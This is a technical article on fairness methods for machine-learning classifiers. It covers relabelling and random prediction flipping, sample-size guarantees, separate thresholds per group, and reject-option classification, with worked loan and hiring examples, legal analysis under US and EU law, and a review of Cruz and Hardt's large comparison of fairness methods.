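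Massaging and path-specific removal change only labels or their probabilities, while attribute repair changes more than that. Reweighing leaves each record as it was but changes how often each kind of person occurs. For example, of the five women among the ten applicants, one applied for a board job, a share of 0.2. She got the job, so her weight is 1.5. The women's weights add up to five, so the weighted share of women applying for board jobs rises to 1.5/5 = 0.3.

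| Type of job | Women, actual | Women, weighted | Men, actual | Men, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Healthcare | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Education | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Consider again a tree that uses only the type of job. In the weighted data, the positive labels in healthcare outweigh the negative ones by 2.25 to 2. The tree accepts all board and healthcare applicants and rejects all education applicants. In the weighted data, it accepts all the men and 60% of the women, a gap of 0.40. Among the actual applicants, it accepts all the men and 40% of the women, a gap of 0.60. Measuring the gap on the weighted data would therefore understate it by a third.

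*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) describes the same side effect from a more favourable angle. Under the paper's model of how labels become biased, suitable weights make training on biased labels equivalent to training on the true ones. The relation is

weight × P(biased label | attributes) = φ(attributes) × P(true label | attributes),

where φ is a factor that depends only on a person's attributes. It makes some kinds of people more common in training than they really are. The weights therefore correct the labels at the price of a slightly different distribution of attributes. A very flexible classifier may hardly notice this, because it can fit each kind of person separately. A simple one has to compromise between different people, and φ affects whose labels count for more in the compromise.

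Zhang and colleagues' limit on sampling error applies to every classifier that the learning algorithm could have chosen, whatever data it trained on, provided that the engineer measures its predictions on the original records. The engineer can therefore change more than the labels and still have a guarantee, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that only the labels should change. After reweighing, it is enough to run the classifier on the original applicants and count each one once. For the tree above, this gives the correct gap of 0.60.

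Attribute repair can also have a guarantee if new people's records go through the same transformation, as Sohn and colleagues assume. The transformation and the classifier then form a single, more complicated classifier of the original attributes, and the engineer can measure the gap in its decisions directly. The guarantee fails if the engineer repairs the attributes, checks the gap in the repaired data, and then gives the classifier new people's unrepaired records.

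### Relabelling, then flipping predictions

Changing the labels changes what the classifier learns, and with it the error bias. An engineer therefore can't calculate in advance how much of each correction to make. Zhang and colleagues handle them one after the other:

1. Train a classifier on the original data and add its error bias to the gap in the labels. If the sum is within the bound τ in either direction, stop. Otherwise, change labels until the gap in the data is at most τ.
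2. Train a new classifier on the edited data and add its error bias to the remaining gap. If the sum is within τ, stop. Otherwise, adjust the classifier's predictions until it is.

For the adjustment they use a simple procedure called RandomFlip, which reverses some predictions by lot. Let σ be the room left under the bound, τ minus the size of the gap in the edited labels. It is enough to bring the difference between false positives and false negatives to at most σ/2 in each group. If c+ has too many false positives, the procedure reverses each positive prediction in c+ with a probability p₊ between

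(FP₊ − FN₊ − σ/2) × n₊ / (positive predictions in c+)

and

(FP₊ − FN₊) × n₊ / (positive predictions in c+).

The lower value leaves as much imbalance as the bound allows, and the higher one removes it completely. If a group has too many false negatives, the procedure reverses negative predictions instead, using a similar formula.

In the example with one false positive among the men and one false negative among the women, the classifier hires four of five men. Removing the imbalance requires p₊ = 0.2 × 5/4 = 0.25, so each man with a positive prediction has a one-in-four chance of being rejected instead. The classifier rejects three of five women, and each of them now gets the job with probability 0.2 × 5/3 = 1/3. On average, the firm then hires three men and three women. Reducing the gap only to 0.05 would take probabilities of about 0.22 for the men and 0.29 for the women.

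The result is exact only on average. With so few applicants, there is a 9% chance that the lottery changes nobody's outcome and leaves the gap at 0.40. Among thousands of applicants, the random variation would be small.

The lottery also tends to reverse predictions that were correct. Only one of the four men with positive predictions was a false positive, so on average three-quarters of the reversals among men turn a correct prediction into a mistake. The expected number of correct predictions, measured against the relabelled outcomes, falls from 8 out of 10 to about 7.2. Reversing only the two mistaken predictions would have raised it to 10, but an engineer doesn't know which predictions for new people are mistaken.

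When used on real applicants, RandomFlip can also give two men with identical records different answers, and neither the employer nor the men could give a reason for the difference. It requires the applicant's sex for each decision, so the second phase loses one of the advantages of massaging.

Zhang and colleagues chose RandomFlip so they could test their theory with any type of classifier, but they note that an engineer could adapt existing methods for equalizing error rates. These methods fit the framework because, once both groups have the same share of positive labels, a classifier whose true positive and false positive rates are each equal across the groups has an error bias of zero. Adjusting the score cut-off for each group would also reach the bound, with fewer mistakes than random flipping.

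Without relabelling, RandomFlip as defined can't close the whole gap in the original classifier, because it makes the predictions match the labels' positive rates, and the original labels have a gap. It could easily be changed to aim for equal rates, and then flipping alone could close the gap. Relabelling first presumably leaves fewer decisions to chance, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare the two-phase method with flipping alone.

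### How many records the guarantee needs

The engineer measures the gap in a sample, and the gap in the population may be larger. Zhang and colleagues limit the difference using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. It states that a share estimated from n independent people is wrong by x or more with a probability of at most 2 exp(−2nx²). Applying it to both groups, and allowing for the choice among classifiers, they find that the gap among new people is at most τ + t with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where

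δ = 4 × H² × exp(−t² × n₊ × n₋ / n).

Here t is a margin for sampling error and H is the number of classifiers from which the learning algorithm can choose. H matters because the algorithm uses the data to choose. With many candidates, some will have a small gap in the sample by chance, and the algorithm may choose one of them.

Suppose the groups are the same size, there are 1,000 candidates, and the engineer wants 95% confidence with t = 0.05. Then n₊n₋/n is n/4, and the condition is

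4 × 1,000² × exp(−0.000625 × n) ≤ 0.05,

which requires about 29,000 records. With τ = 0.05 this guarantees a gap of at most 0.10, twice the bound that the user asked for. To guarantee 0.05, the engineer could aim for a measured gap of 0.025 and allow a margin of 0.025, but halving the margin quadruples the number of records to about 116,000.

The formula seems to square H unnecessarily. The usual way of allowing for several candidates multiplies the probability of error by H only once, which would reduce the requirement from 29,000 records to about 18,000.

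But 1,000 candidates is very few. A decision tree of unlimited size with ten yes-or-no attributes can represent 2¹⁰²⁴ different classifiers. For types of model with infinitely many versions, Zhang and colleagues replace H with an expression based on the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a type of model can label in every possible way. A linear classifier adds up weighted attributes and compares the total with a cut-off. With ten attributes, its VC dimension is 11.

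| Classifier | Records needed for t = 0.05 and 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One classifier, checked on fresh records | 7,000 |
| 1,000 candidates | 29,000 |
| Linear classifier with ten attributes | 200,000 |
| Any decision tree with ten yes-or-no attributes | 2.3 million |

Most engineers would probably do better to set some records aside, as in the first row, and use them neither for training nor for choosing the flipping probabilities. The classifier can't then have been fitted to chance patterns in those records, so H is 1 however complicated the classifier is, and 7,000 fresh records are enough. Even that number is cautious, because Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case. The textbook interval for a difference between two proportions needs about 1,500.

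These figures all assume groups of equal size. If one group is small, the precision depends mainly on its size, because n₊n₋/n is always less than the number of people in the smaller group. For the Adult data, n₊n₋/n is about 10,800, compared with 12,200 if the sexes had been equally common. The guarantee also assumes that new people come from the same population as those in the sample. A larger sample does not help if a recession changes who applies for loans, or if applicants learn how to get a favorable prediction.

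### The experiment

To test a claim about the whole population, Zhang and colleagues needed a population whose true gap they knew. They fitted a causal model to the Adult data, with each of its 11 attributes reduced to two values, and treated the model as the true population. In this model, men's rate of high incomes exceeds women's by 0.13. They then drew 100 training datasets at each of three sizes (500, 2,000 and 10,000 artificial people) and set τ = 0.05.

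Before any repair, the average gap in the predictions was close to the gap in the population, between 0.130 and 0.139 for decision trees and between 0.120 and 0.150 for support vector machines. Zhang and colleagues then massaged the data until the gap in the labels was almost zero, trained a decision tree, and used RandomFlip to bring its error bias below 0.05. They tested attribute repair in the same way. These are the average gaps in predictions for the population:

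| Training records | Relabelling and flipping | Relabelling only | Attribute repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.015 | 0.068 | 0.092 |
| 2,000 | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.061 | 0.107 |

Relabelling alone removed about half of the gap, but the remaining gap still exceeded the bound. Using twenty times as many records barely helped, which is expected if the remaining gap comes from the classifier's errors and not from sampling. Adding the second phase brought the average gap well within the bound.

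Individual classifiers can exceed the bound even when the average is within it. Zhang and colleagues report the variance of each result. With 500 training records, the standard deviation after both phases was about 0.03. If the results followed a bell curve, roughly 15 of the 100 classifiers had a gap larger than 0.05 in either direction, compared with about two when there were 10,000 records.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Even with equal groups and only 1,000 candidate classifiers, 10,000 records give a margin of 0.085. The guaranteed limit would be 0.135, which is larger than the gap before any repair, so the guarantee is uninformative at this sample size. The actual gaps averaged 0.013.

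As in their comparison with path-specific removal, Zhang and colleagues applied attribute repair only to the training data, not to new people. Their version must also have changed the labels, because the gap in the labels fell to about zero. The experiment confirms that a mismatch between repaired and unrepaired attributes can bring back most of a gap, but it doesn't show how attribute repair performs when used as intended.

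Because the population is artificial, some of the assumptions that are hardest to satisfy hold automatically. There are no hidden causes, nothing influences a person's sex, and new people come from exactly the same distribution as the training data. The experiment tests the mathematics well under those conditions, but those conditions may not hold for real applicants.

Flipping is not always necessary either. The classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained after path-specific removal met the bound without any adjustment. In such a case, the two-phase method would stop after checking the new classifier.

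Zhang and colleagues do not report the accuracy of any classifier in the two-phase experiment, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost in narrowing the gap. The formula for random flips that keep the number of positive predictions fixed gives a rough estimate. If one-third of the people are women and the classifier is right 80% to 85% of the time, narrowing the gap by 0.05 through random flips would lower accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, in addition to any loss from relabelling.

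## Setting a separate threshold for each group

RandomFlip is as likely to reverse a clear-cut decision as a borderline one. Most classifiers calculate a score before they decide, and an engineer who has the scores can choose more carefully which decisions to change. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to reach equalized odds by giving each group its own threshold. The engineer needs only each person's score, group and label to set the thresholds, so an organisation can apply the method to a system it bought.

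### Why equal error rates can require a lottery

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women as high, medium or low. Half of each sex would repay a loan.

| Score | Men who would repay | Men who would default | Women who would repay | Women who would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 0 | 300 | 100 |
| Medium | 250 | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| Low | 50 | 350 | 100 | 250 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows which error rates a score makes possible. It plots the true positive rate (the share of repayers who get a loan) against the false positive rate (the share of defaulters who get one) as the threshold falls. These are the points for the two groups:

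| Lender approves | Men: false positive rate, true positive rate | Women: false positive rate, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| High scores | 0, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.60 |
| High and medium scores | 0.30, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.80 |
| Everyone | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Three straight lines connect the points to complete each curve. The lender can reach any position on a line by choosing at random which applicants with a given score to approve. For example, approving all the high-scoring men and a random half of the medium-scoring men gives rates of 0.15 and 0.65, halfway between two of the men's points. Other ways of randomizing let the lender reach any position between the curve and the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Decisions on the diagonal are no better than chance.

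To maximize accuracy, the lender approves men with high or medium scores but only women with high scores. This is because 62.5% of medium-scoring men would repay, compared with 40% of medium-scoring women. These decisions are right for 80% of the men and 70% of the women, or 75% overall. But 90% of the men who would repay get a loan, compared with 60% of the women who would.

Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie in the region under both curves. Here the women's region is entirely inside the men's, and the most accurate point in it is (0.20, 0.60), where the women already are. No threshold puts the men there, because the point lies below their curve. The lender has to make the men's decisions worse on purpose, for instance by giving each man with a high or medium score a two-thirds chance of a loan. The men's accuracy falls to 70%, the same as the women's.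 No woman gains anything, and 150 men who would have repaid lose their loans.

If the two curves cross, one fixed threshold per group is enough at that point, but accuracy there may be poor. At any other point, decisions for at least one group must be partly random. Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker standard called equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. One fixed threshold per group can usually meet it when scores are fine-grained.

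They compared these standards on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. Their imaginary lender profits from a loan if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of avoiding default. A single threshold for all races kept 99.3% of the profit that the lender could make with the best threshold for each race. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and equal positive rates 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default less well for minorities, and the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the group whose defaults were hardest to predict.

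### Allowing a small difference

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, extended the method to a bound r on the difference in error rates. Each group s gets its own point, with a false positive rate FPRₛ and a true positive rate TPRₛ. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the problem is to

minimize Σ [P(s, Y = negative) × FPRₛ + P(s, Y = positive) × (1 − TPRₛ)], subject to

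|FPRₐ − FPR_b| ≤ r and |TPRₐ − TPR_b| ≤ r for every pair of groups a and b,

with each group's point inside its own ROC region. The sum is the share of decisions that are wrong. Everything in the problem is linear, so a standard solver finds the best points quickly. Cruz and Hardt published a software package that does this, since popular toolkits offered only exact equality.

In the loan example with r = 0.05, the women stay at (0.20, 0.60), because no other point is as accurate for them. The men's true positive rate can be 0.05 higher than the women's and their false positive rate 0.05 lower, which puts them at (0.15, 0.65), a point on the men's curve. The lender approves every man with a high score and half of those with a medium score, so the men's accuracy is 75% and the overall accuracy is 72.5%. Allowing a difference of 0.05 recovers half of the accuracy lost to exact equality. The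 lender still needs a lottery only because the example has three scores. With finer scores, it could put a threshold in the middle of the medium band.

The bound holds in the data that the engineer used to set the thresholds. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, point out that no finite sample can establish exact equality for the population. They give a test that distinguishes a classifier with equal error rates from one whose rates differ by at least α, with a probability of error below δ, if

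n > 16 × ln(32/δ) / (α² × P),

where P is the share of people in the rarest combination of group and label. With α and δ both 0.05 and four equally common combinations, this comes to about 165,000 records. The formula is cautious. By the textbook interval for a difference between two proportions, about 770 people in each combination are enough to estimate each difference to within 0.05. But if women who would default are only 2% of the records, even that takes 38,500 records.

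Checking error rates on new people is also harder than checking positive rates, because it requires knowing their true outcomes. A lender has to wait to see who defaults, and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### A bound on positive rates

The same program can limit the gap in positive rates. If πₛ is the share of group s with a positive label, then

positive rateₛ = πₛ × TPRₛ + (1 − πₛ) × FPRₛ.

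This is linear too, so the engineer can replace the limits on error rates with a limit of τ on the difference between these rates.

In the loan example, the most accurate rule approves 60% of men and 40% of women. To bring this gap within τ = 0.05, the lender can refuse medium-scoring men or approve medium-scoring women. Approving a random medium-scoring woman is right 40% of the time and refusing her is right 60% of the time, so each approval lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Refusing a random medium-scoring man lowers it by 0.25. The lender therefore loses the least accuracy by approving 150 of the 250 medium-scoring women, which raises women's approval rate to 55% and reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 30 out of 2,000 applicants.

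| Requirement | Men approved | Women approved | True positive rates (men, women) | False positive rates (men, women) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | High and medium | High | 90%, 60% | 30%, 20% | 75% |
| Equal error rates | Two-thirds of high and medium | High | 60%, 60% | 20%, 20% | 70% |
| Error rates within 0.05 | High, half of medium | High | 65%, 60% | 15%, 20% | 72.5% |
| Positive rates within 0.05 | High and medium | High, 60% of medium | 90%, 72% | 30%, 38% | 73.5% |

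The bound on positive rates costs less here and gives loans to more women instead of taking loans away from men. But women who would repay are still much less likely to get a loan than men who would.

Reject-option classification is an older way of changing borderline decisions. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, start from Žliobaitė and colleagues' model of bias, in which prejudice changes only the outcomes near the cut-off. The method therefore sets aside the classifier's decision whenever the score is within η of 0.5, and gives the positive outcome to members of c- and the negative outcome to members of c+.

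Among the ten job applicants, a cut-off of 50% reproduces the original decisions, with four men and two women hired. With η = 0.20, the band runs from 30% to 70%. The rejected woman who scored 40% is now hired, the hired man who scored 69% is now rejected, and the gap falls from 0.40 to zero. Massaging would change the labels of the same two people before training, whereas this method changes the decisions about them after training.

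The band is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 − η for women and 0.5 + η for men. If the scores are reliable probabilities and the groups are the same size, moving both thresholds by the same distance closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy. If one group is smaller, its threshold should move further, because each changed decision has a larger effect on that group's rate.

Kamiran and colleagues suggest that a domain expert choose η, or that an engineer estimate it from data known to be free of discrimination. They also describe a version that doesn't use probabilities and treats a case as uncertain when several classifiers disagree about it. The open-source version, AIF360's *RejectOptionClassification*, lets the user set a bound instead. By default, the gap in positive rates must be between −0.05 and 0.05, and the program tries 100 cut-offs with 50 band widths for each. Because the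 centre of the band can move, the two thresholds can be at different distances from 0.5.

### How much accuracy the method gives up

Hardt and colleagues prove that building fairness into the training cannot improve on setting thresholds afterward if the score is good enough. The ideal score is the true probability of a positive label given everything recorded about a person, including group membership. They show that thresholds on this score, with a lottery where necessary, give the most accurate classifier that satisfies equalized odds.

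Real scores only approximate the ideal score, but a good approximation is nearly as useful. Let d be the largest difference, across all groups, labels and thresholds, between the share of people above the threshold under the real score and the share under the ideal one. The loss from using the real score is then at most 2√2 × d. If d is 0.01, the adjusted classifier's accuracy is within about 2.8 percentage points of the best possible under equalized odds. In practice, d can't be calculated because the ideal score is unknown. Even the best possible classifier under equalized odds may also be inaccurate.

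Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in which the method fails badly. In one version, half of the people have a positive label, and group membership matches the label 90% of the time. Another attribute matches it 80% of the time, independently of group once the label is known. The most accurate classifier predicts the label from group membership alone. Because its decisions contain no other information, the only way to equalize the error rates is to give everyone the same chance of a positive prediction, which reduces accuracy to 50%. A classifier that used only the other attribute would satisfy equalized odds and be right 80% of the time.

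The failure occurs because the classifier outputs decisions instead of probabilities. In the group where most labels are positive, the probability of a positive label is 97% if the other attribute is positive and 69% if it is not. In the other group, the probabilities are 31% and 3%. A threshold of 80% for the first group and 20% for the second reproduces the classifier that uses only the other attribute. An engineer can avoid this failure by keeping the probabilities.

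Another example from Woodworth and colleagues shows a problem that is harder to avoid. The model in it may use only one attribute and chooses group membership, so its score contains nothing else, and no threshold can recover the missing information. They conclude that training should take fairness into account, and they propose a two-step procedure that constrains the training on half of the data and corrects the resulting classifier with the other half. Finding the best constrained classifier is computationally hard, so they also offer a weaker constraint that is practical for linear models.

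Both examples require group membership to be a better predictor than anything else, and the second also requires a severely restricted model. Cruz and Hardt found no such failures in their large experiment on survey data, probably because modern methods for tabular data produce scores close to the ideal. They did not test images or text.

### Meeting several criteria at once

A regulator may want groups to have similar error rates, similar positive rates and predictive parity, which means that approved applicants from each group repay equally often. These three requirements conflict when the groups have different shares of positive labels. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another would repay, and a lender has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20 in both. These equal error rates satisfy equalized odds, but the lender approves 56% of the first group and 44% of the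 second. Among approved applicants, 86% of the first group would repay, compared with 73% of the second.

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, look for points on the ROC plot that keep all three differences small. Predictive parity is awkward because the share of approved people who repay is a ratio:

πₛ × TPRₛ / [πₛ × TPRₛ + (1 − πₛ) × FPRₛ].

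A limit on the difference between two such ratios is not linear. Jiang and Dobriban therefore fix a central value q and require every group's ratio to be within δ/2 of it. Multiplying by the denominator makes this constraint linear. They solve the program for each q in a grid and keep the best result. Finally, they randomize between thresholds to reach the chosen points while changing as few of the original decisions as possible.

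On the COMPAS data and a newer census dataset, the method kept all three differences within set limits, with a loss of accuracy close to the theoretical minimum. The paper cautions that estimates from small samples are noisy and can leave the problem with no solution.

### What the thresholds assume about causes

Setting thresholds requires no causal graph. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because nobody has to defend assumptions about individual attributes, but they also show what it costs. They describe two situations:

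- Group membership affects repayment. A person's financial record reflects repayment and is otherwise unrelated to group. The most accurate score adds a bonus or penalty for group membership to the financial record.
- Group membership affects wealth, and wealth alone determines the chance of repayment. The most accurate score is simply wealth.

Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that group, repayment and score have the same joint distribution in both situations, although many people would call the first score profiling and accept the second. Any test based only on those three quantities therefore gives the same result for both scores, and both violate equalized odds. The correction removes the use of group membership in the first situation but introduces it in the second, where it adjusts people's wealth up or down according to their group.

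Error-rate standards also assume that the recorded labels are correct, even if past prejudice shaped them. Hardt and colleagues therefore advise choosing a reliable outcome to predict. They also say that neither passing nor failing their test proves anything about fairness without further investigation.

Zhang and colleagues say that several causal repair methods, including their own path-specific removal, are unsuitable for adjusting predictions. Post-processing has to change each person's prediction separately, whereas these methods turn one whole dataset into another. Capuchin, for example, repairs data by adding and deleting rows, but a bank can't add or delete applicants.

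The objection seems too broad for path-specific removal, because a bank could still use this method to decide one case at a time. An engineer could calculate the method's table of approval probabilities from a classifier's predictions. The bank could then look up each new applicant in the table and approve them at random with the listed probability. The bank would need to know the applicant's race, and the table would have to cover every combination of attributes.

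### Different treatment for equal scores

The main objection to separate thresholds is that they treat similar people differently because of their group. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a conflict between group fairness and individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar decisions. A single threshold treats similar people consistently but can produce different acceptance rates across groups, which separate thresholds can equalise.

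In the loan example, a lender under exact equalized odds refuses a third of the men with high scores, although all of them would repay, and approves every woman with a high score, although a quarter of them would default. However, repayment rates also differ between men and women with the same score. Among medium scorers, 62.5% of men would repay, compared with only 40% of women. The most accurate single threshold would approve everyone with a high or medium score, for an accuracy of 72.5%. The lender would then approve half of the women who would default but only 30% of the men who would.

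In American law, disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, and a separate threshold for each race or sex does this openly. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to "use different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A hiring model's score looks very much like the result of such a test.

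The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* makes race-based adjustments even riskier. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) note in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that the ruling concerned college admissions but contains statements of principle that may apply more broadly. In the American debate, some think the law should forbid any classification by race, while others think it should dismantle the inferior position of oppressed groups. Separate thresholds are hard to defend on the first view.

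European Union law forbids direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic. It allows positive action to compensate for disadvantage, but Weerts and colleagues show that the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this exception strictly:

- In *Kalanke*, the court rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented.
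- In *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference because the employer assessed each candidate individually and could make exceptions in a man's favour.
- In *Abrahamsson*, it rejected a university policy that allowed the hiring of a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

A fixed threshold for each group resembles the rule in *Kalanke* because it applies automatically, without exceptions. Weerts and colleagues conclude that fairness methods would probably be unlawful if courts treated them as quotas. It is also unclear whether a woman with a model score of 0.90 and a man with 0.92 count as equally qualified, because the scores look more precise than they are.

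They reply that many such methods are not positive action. Calling them preferential assumes that the unadjusted system was neutral. If a model's data measure one group badly, or its predictions are less accurate for that group, correcting the problem can be a way to avoid discriminating. The Dutch dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether adjusting its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others would be preferential treatment. The institute said it would not be, and that Breeze was obliged to take measures.

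This argument is stronger when the score underestimates how many women will repay than when the score is accurate and the groups really do repay at different rates. In the second case, requiring equal positive rates works much like a quota.

Hardt and colleagues defend equal error rates on different grounds. Under a single threshold, a group whose members are hard to predict bears the burden of the lender's poor predictions. Requiring equal error rates shifts this burden to the lender, who can reduce it by collecting better data. In the loan example, a score that predicted women's repayment as well as men's would let the lender meet equalized odds with 80% accuracy. Until then, however, the men who lose loans in the lottery bear part of the burden, and they can't improve the score.

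### Using sensitive data under the AI Act

An organisation must also know each person's group to apply separate thresholds. European data protection law restricts the use of special categories of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the rules on using such data to correct bias. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

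The AI Act previously gave this permission only to providers (developers) of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and all of these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
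- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was necessary and why other data would not do.

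The extension does not require anyone to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to do so, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the obligations for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Article 4a suits an engineer who uses ethnicity data to measure a gap, edit training data or choose a threshold, and then deletes the data. It is a poor fit for a lender that looks up each new applicant's ethnicity to apply the threshold for their group, because the lender would keep needing new ethnicity data. Even where the article permits the processing, it settles only the data protection question, and the lender would still have to show that the different thresholds are not direct discrimination.

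## Eleven thousand models compared: what each approach costs in accuracy

Since Hardt and colleagues proposed separate thresholds in 2016, hundreds of papers have offered more elaborate methods meant to do better. Cruz and Hardt tested a selection of them by training 11,000 models. In every test, setting thresholds for the most accurate model gave a trade-off at least as good as any other method's.

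### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Researchers usually required post-processing to equalize error rates exactly, while their new method left a small difference between groups. A looser requirement reduces accuracy less, so the comparison favoured the new method. They also compared methods that started from different models, and a better model can make up for a worse way of enforcing fairness.

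The lender in the previous section illustrates both errors. Its accuracy was 70% when error rates had to be equal. Suppose a rival sells a model that was trained with a fairness constraint, is right for 75% of applicants, and has error rates that differ by 0.05. Compared with the lender's 70%, the rival's method seems to gain five percentage points of accuracy.

Half of that lead disappears if the lender is allowed the same difference of 0.05, which raises its accuracy to 72.5%. The other half could come from the rival's way of enforcing fairness or from better scores. To find out, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" a model by keeping its scores, dropping the constraint, and choosing the most accurate threshold for each group.

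Say the rival's score sorts men exactly as the lender's does but sorts women better. Its high band contains 350 women who would repay and 100 who would default, its medium band 50 and 100, and its low band 100 and 300. This is the accuracy that thresholds (with a lottery where necessary) can get from each score:

| Score | No constraint | Error rates within 0.05 | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
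| Lender's | 75% | 72.5% | 70% |
| Rival's | 77.5% | 76% | 75% |

The rest of the rival's lead comes from its better scores. Its fairness method lost some of that advantage, because applying thresholds to the same scores would have classified 76% of applicants correctly instead of 75%.

When thresholds are allowed as much unfairness as the model they start from, they are at least as accurate as that model on the data used to set them, because the model's own decisions are among the options. Testing was needed to show whether this also holds for new people, and whether one model, chosen only for its accuracy, is the best starting point for every bound on unfairness.

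### The experiment

Cruz and Hardt used four ordinary learning algorithms: logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct the earlier trees' errors. They combined these with five fairness methods:

- Learned fair representations, the older pre-processing method that replaces records with learned codes.
- A correlation remover, a pre-processing method that subtracts from each attribute whatever a linear formula can predict from group membership.
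- Exponentiated gradient, an in-processing method that retrains a model many times while changing how much errors on different people count.
- Grid search, which tries a fixed set of such changes.
- FairGBM, a version of gradient boosting with a built-in fairness constraint.

Not every method works with every algorithm, which left 16 pairs. Adding the four algorithms on their own made 20 approaches. Each approach was tried with 50 randomly chosen settings, for 1,000 models per test.

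The 11 tests used six datasets. Five tests used records from the American Community Survey and compared the four largest racial groups. Another five repeated these with only white and Black respondents, which makes the constraint easier to meet. The last used MEPS, a much smaller survey of medical care.

For each of the survey tasks, Cruz and Hardt trained the models on 60% of the records. They unprocessed all 1,000 models on another 20% and picked the most accurate one, ignoring fairness. They used the same records to set its thresholds for each permitted difference in error rates, in steps of 0.01. They then tested every version of this model, and all 1,000 original models, on the remaining 20%.

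No original model did significantly better than the post-processed one at any level of unfairness. The test was slightly biased against post-processing, because any of a competitor's 1,000 models could beat it, including one that happened to suit the test records, while post-processing used a single model chosen beforehand.

Post-processing was also fast, usually taking a few seconds to solve for the thresholds, whereas exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as plain gradient boosting. The constrained models varied widely in how well they met their constraints, so an engineer aiming for a particular bound might have to train many of them.

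### How pre-processing did

The two pre-processing methods did poorly at making models fairer. Learned fair representations could bring groups' error rates close together, but accuracy fell sharply. However, on two of the five main tasks, the most accurate starting model was trained on pre-processed data.

| Prediction task | Records | How the most accurate model was trained |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Gradient boosting alone |
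| Public health insurance | 1.1 million | Gradient boosting alone |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | Gradient boosting after correlation removal |
| Employment | 2.3 million | Gradient boosting after correlation removal |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Gradient boosting with grid search |

Cruz and Hardt infer that the fairness method helped in these cases by producing more accurate scores. The result could also be due to chance, because each task had 300 models based on gradient boosting and the best few may have been nearly equal. Either way, an engineer has no reason to exclude pre-processed models when searching for an accurate starting point. The correlation remover removes only linear relationships, and gradient boosting can pick up others, so much of the information about race probably remained.

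The experiment did not include massaging, Kamiran and Calders's reweighing, Feldman and colleagues' attribute repair or any causal method. Its poor results therefore apply only to the two pre-processing methods tested, and to one kind of criterion, equal error rates. Methods designed to close the gap in positive rates, or to remove only a particular causal effect, have a different goal.

All the datasets were tables, and even the smallest of the five main ones left about 120,000 records for setting thresholds. On MEPS, with about 10,000, the results agreed with the others but were much less certain. Cruz and Hardt suggest that models trained on smaller datasets may have scores further from the true probabilities, in which case other methods could work better than thresholds.

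### In-processing and post-processing often come to the same thing

No one seems to have fully replicated or directly rebutted the experiment, and the older view persists. Ferrara writes that in-processing methods typically achieve the best trade-off because they optimize for accuracy and fairness at the same time.

But training for both at once may offer little advantage. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, studied in-processing methods that minimize

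prediction error + w × unfairness,

where w is the weight given to fairness. They replaced this with two steps. First, they trained a model for accuracy alone. Then they trained a correction to its scores that minimizes

distance from the original predictions + w × unfairness.

For linear and logistic regression, they prove that the two objectives differ only by a constant under a suitable distance measure, so the same model is best under both, whatever the value of w or the measure of unfairness. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in experiments on several datasets the two approaches had similar trade-offs. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also reports that a two-step version matched in-processing almost exactly.

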